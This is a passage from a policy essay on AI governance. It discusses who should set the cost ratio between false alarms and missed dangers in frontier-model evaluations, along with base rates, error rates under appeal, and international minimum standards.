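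In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures for loss and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but warned against relying on this one. Loss does not measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, where it acquires much of its skill at tasks such as coding, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Kaplan also thinks that developers could easily game a limit on loss, and that such a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. A better measure would reduce both false alarms and missed dangers, but the laboratories would still decide how much risk everyone else bears.

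### Dividing the decision

The candidates can share the decision. The calculation needs a definition of danger, a base rate, a test result and a number for how much worse one error is than the other, and different people can supply them. Four possible arrangements follow.

| Arrangement | Who sets the cost ratio | Who estimates the danger | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | Courts or the developer | The developer and its insurer | Nobody can pay for a catastrophe |
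| Limits agreed among laboratories | The laboratories | The laboratories | Other people have no say |
| Approval case by case | A regulator | The regulator and evaluators | The ratio can shift under pressure |
| A ratio set by law, with appeals | The legislature | An independent panel and evaluators | Foreigners and future people have no vote |

In the last arrangement, the people with the best mandate make the value judgement and those with the most skill make the measurements. A legislature might set a cost ratio of 100 for models that could help someone kill thousands of people, and 10 for models that could help with large thefts. It would have to revise these figures as the benefits and harms changed. Politicians may not want to defend such a number, but American agencies already put a dollar value on a life when they write regulations.

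Setting the cost ratio achieves little if the developer can choose the base rate, because the verdict depends on the ratio multiplied by the odds of danger. Lowering the base rate from 10% to 1% has the same effect as dividing the cost ratio by 11. A separate panel should therefore estimate the base rate for each class of model and publish the range of its members' estimates. Evaluators would publish the score, the likelihood ratio and both error rates, and the regulator could confidentially read anything they had to redact.

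These steps have to happen in order. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules because its list of obligations is really a sequence with unstated prerequisites. Likewise, evaluators can't publish comparable error rates until they have common tests, and nobody can apply a legal ratio for weighing the two errors until the law defines what counts as dangerous.

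Appeals need particular care because developers will appeal against halts, but nobody has a commercial reason to appeal against a release. Suppose a regulator uses the 20-task hacking test with a cutoff of 5 and lets every developer whose model fails take a second test, with new tasks, that replaces the first result. The false-alarm rate falls from 4.3% to about 0.2%, but the miss rate nearly doubles, from 5.1% to 9.9%. If outsiders could also challenge releases, and the appeal body combined the old and new results, it would judge every contested model on 40 tasks. With a cutoff of 9, the false-alarm rate would be about 1.5% and the miss rate 0.6%. A developer could also dispute the grading or the base rate on appeal, but it would have to take any objection to the cost ratio to the legislature.

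National laws can't solve the problem that people affected in other countries have no vote. If one country sets a cost ratio of 10 and another sets 160, a developer can release in the first country a model with a 2% chance of being dangerous, and some of the harm will reach the second. For harms that cross borders, the country with the lowest ratio in effect decides for everyone. Lehane calls for compatible international standards, including on when development should slow or stop. Governments could do this without agreeing on a single ratio, by setting a minimum for harms that cross borders and letting each country choose its own for harms that stay at home.
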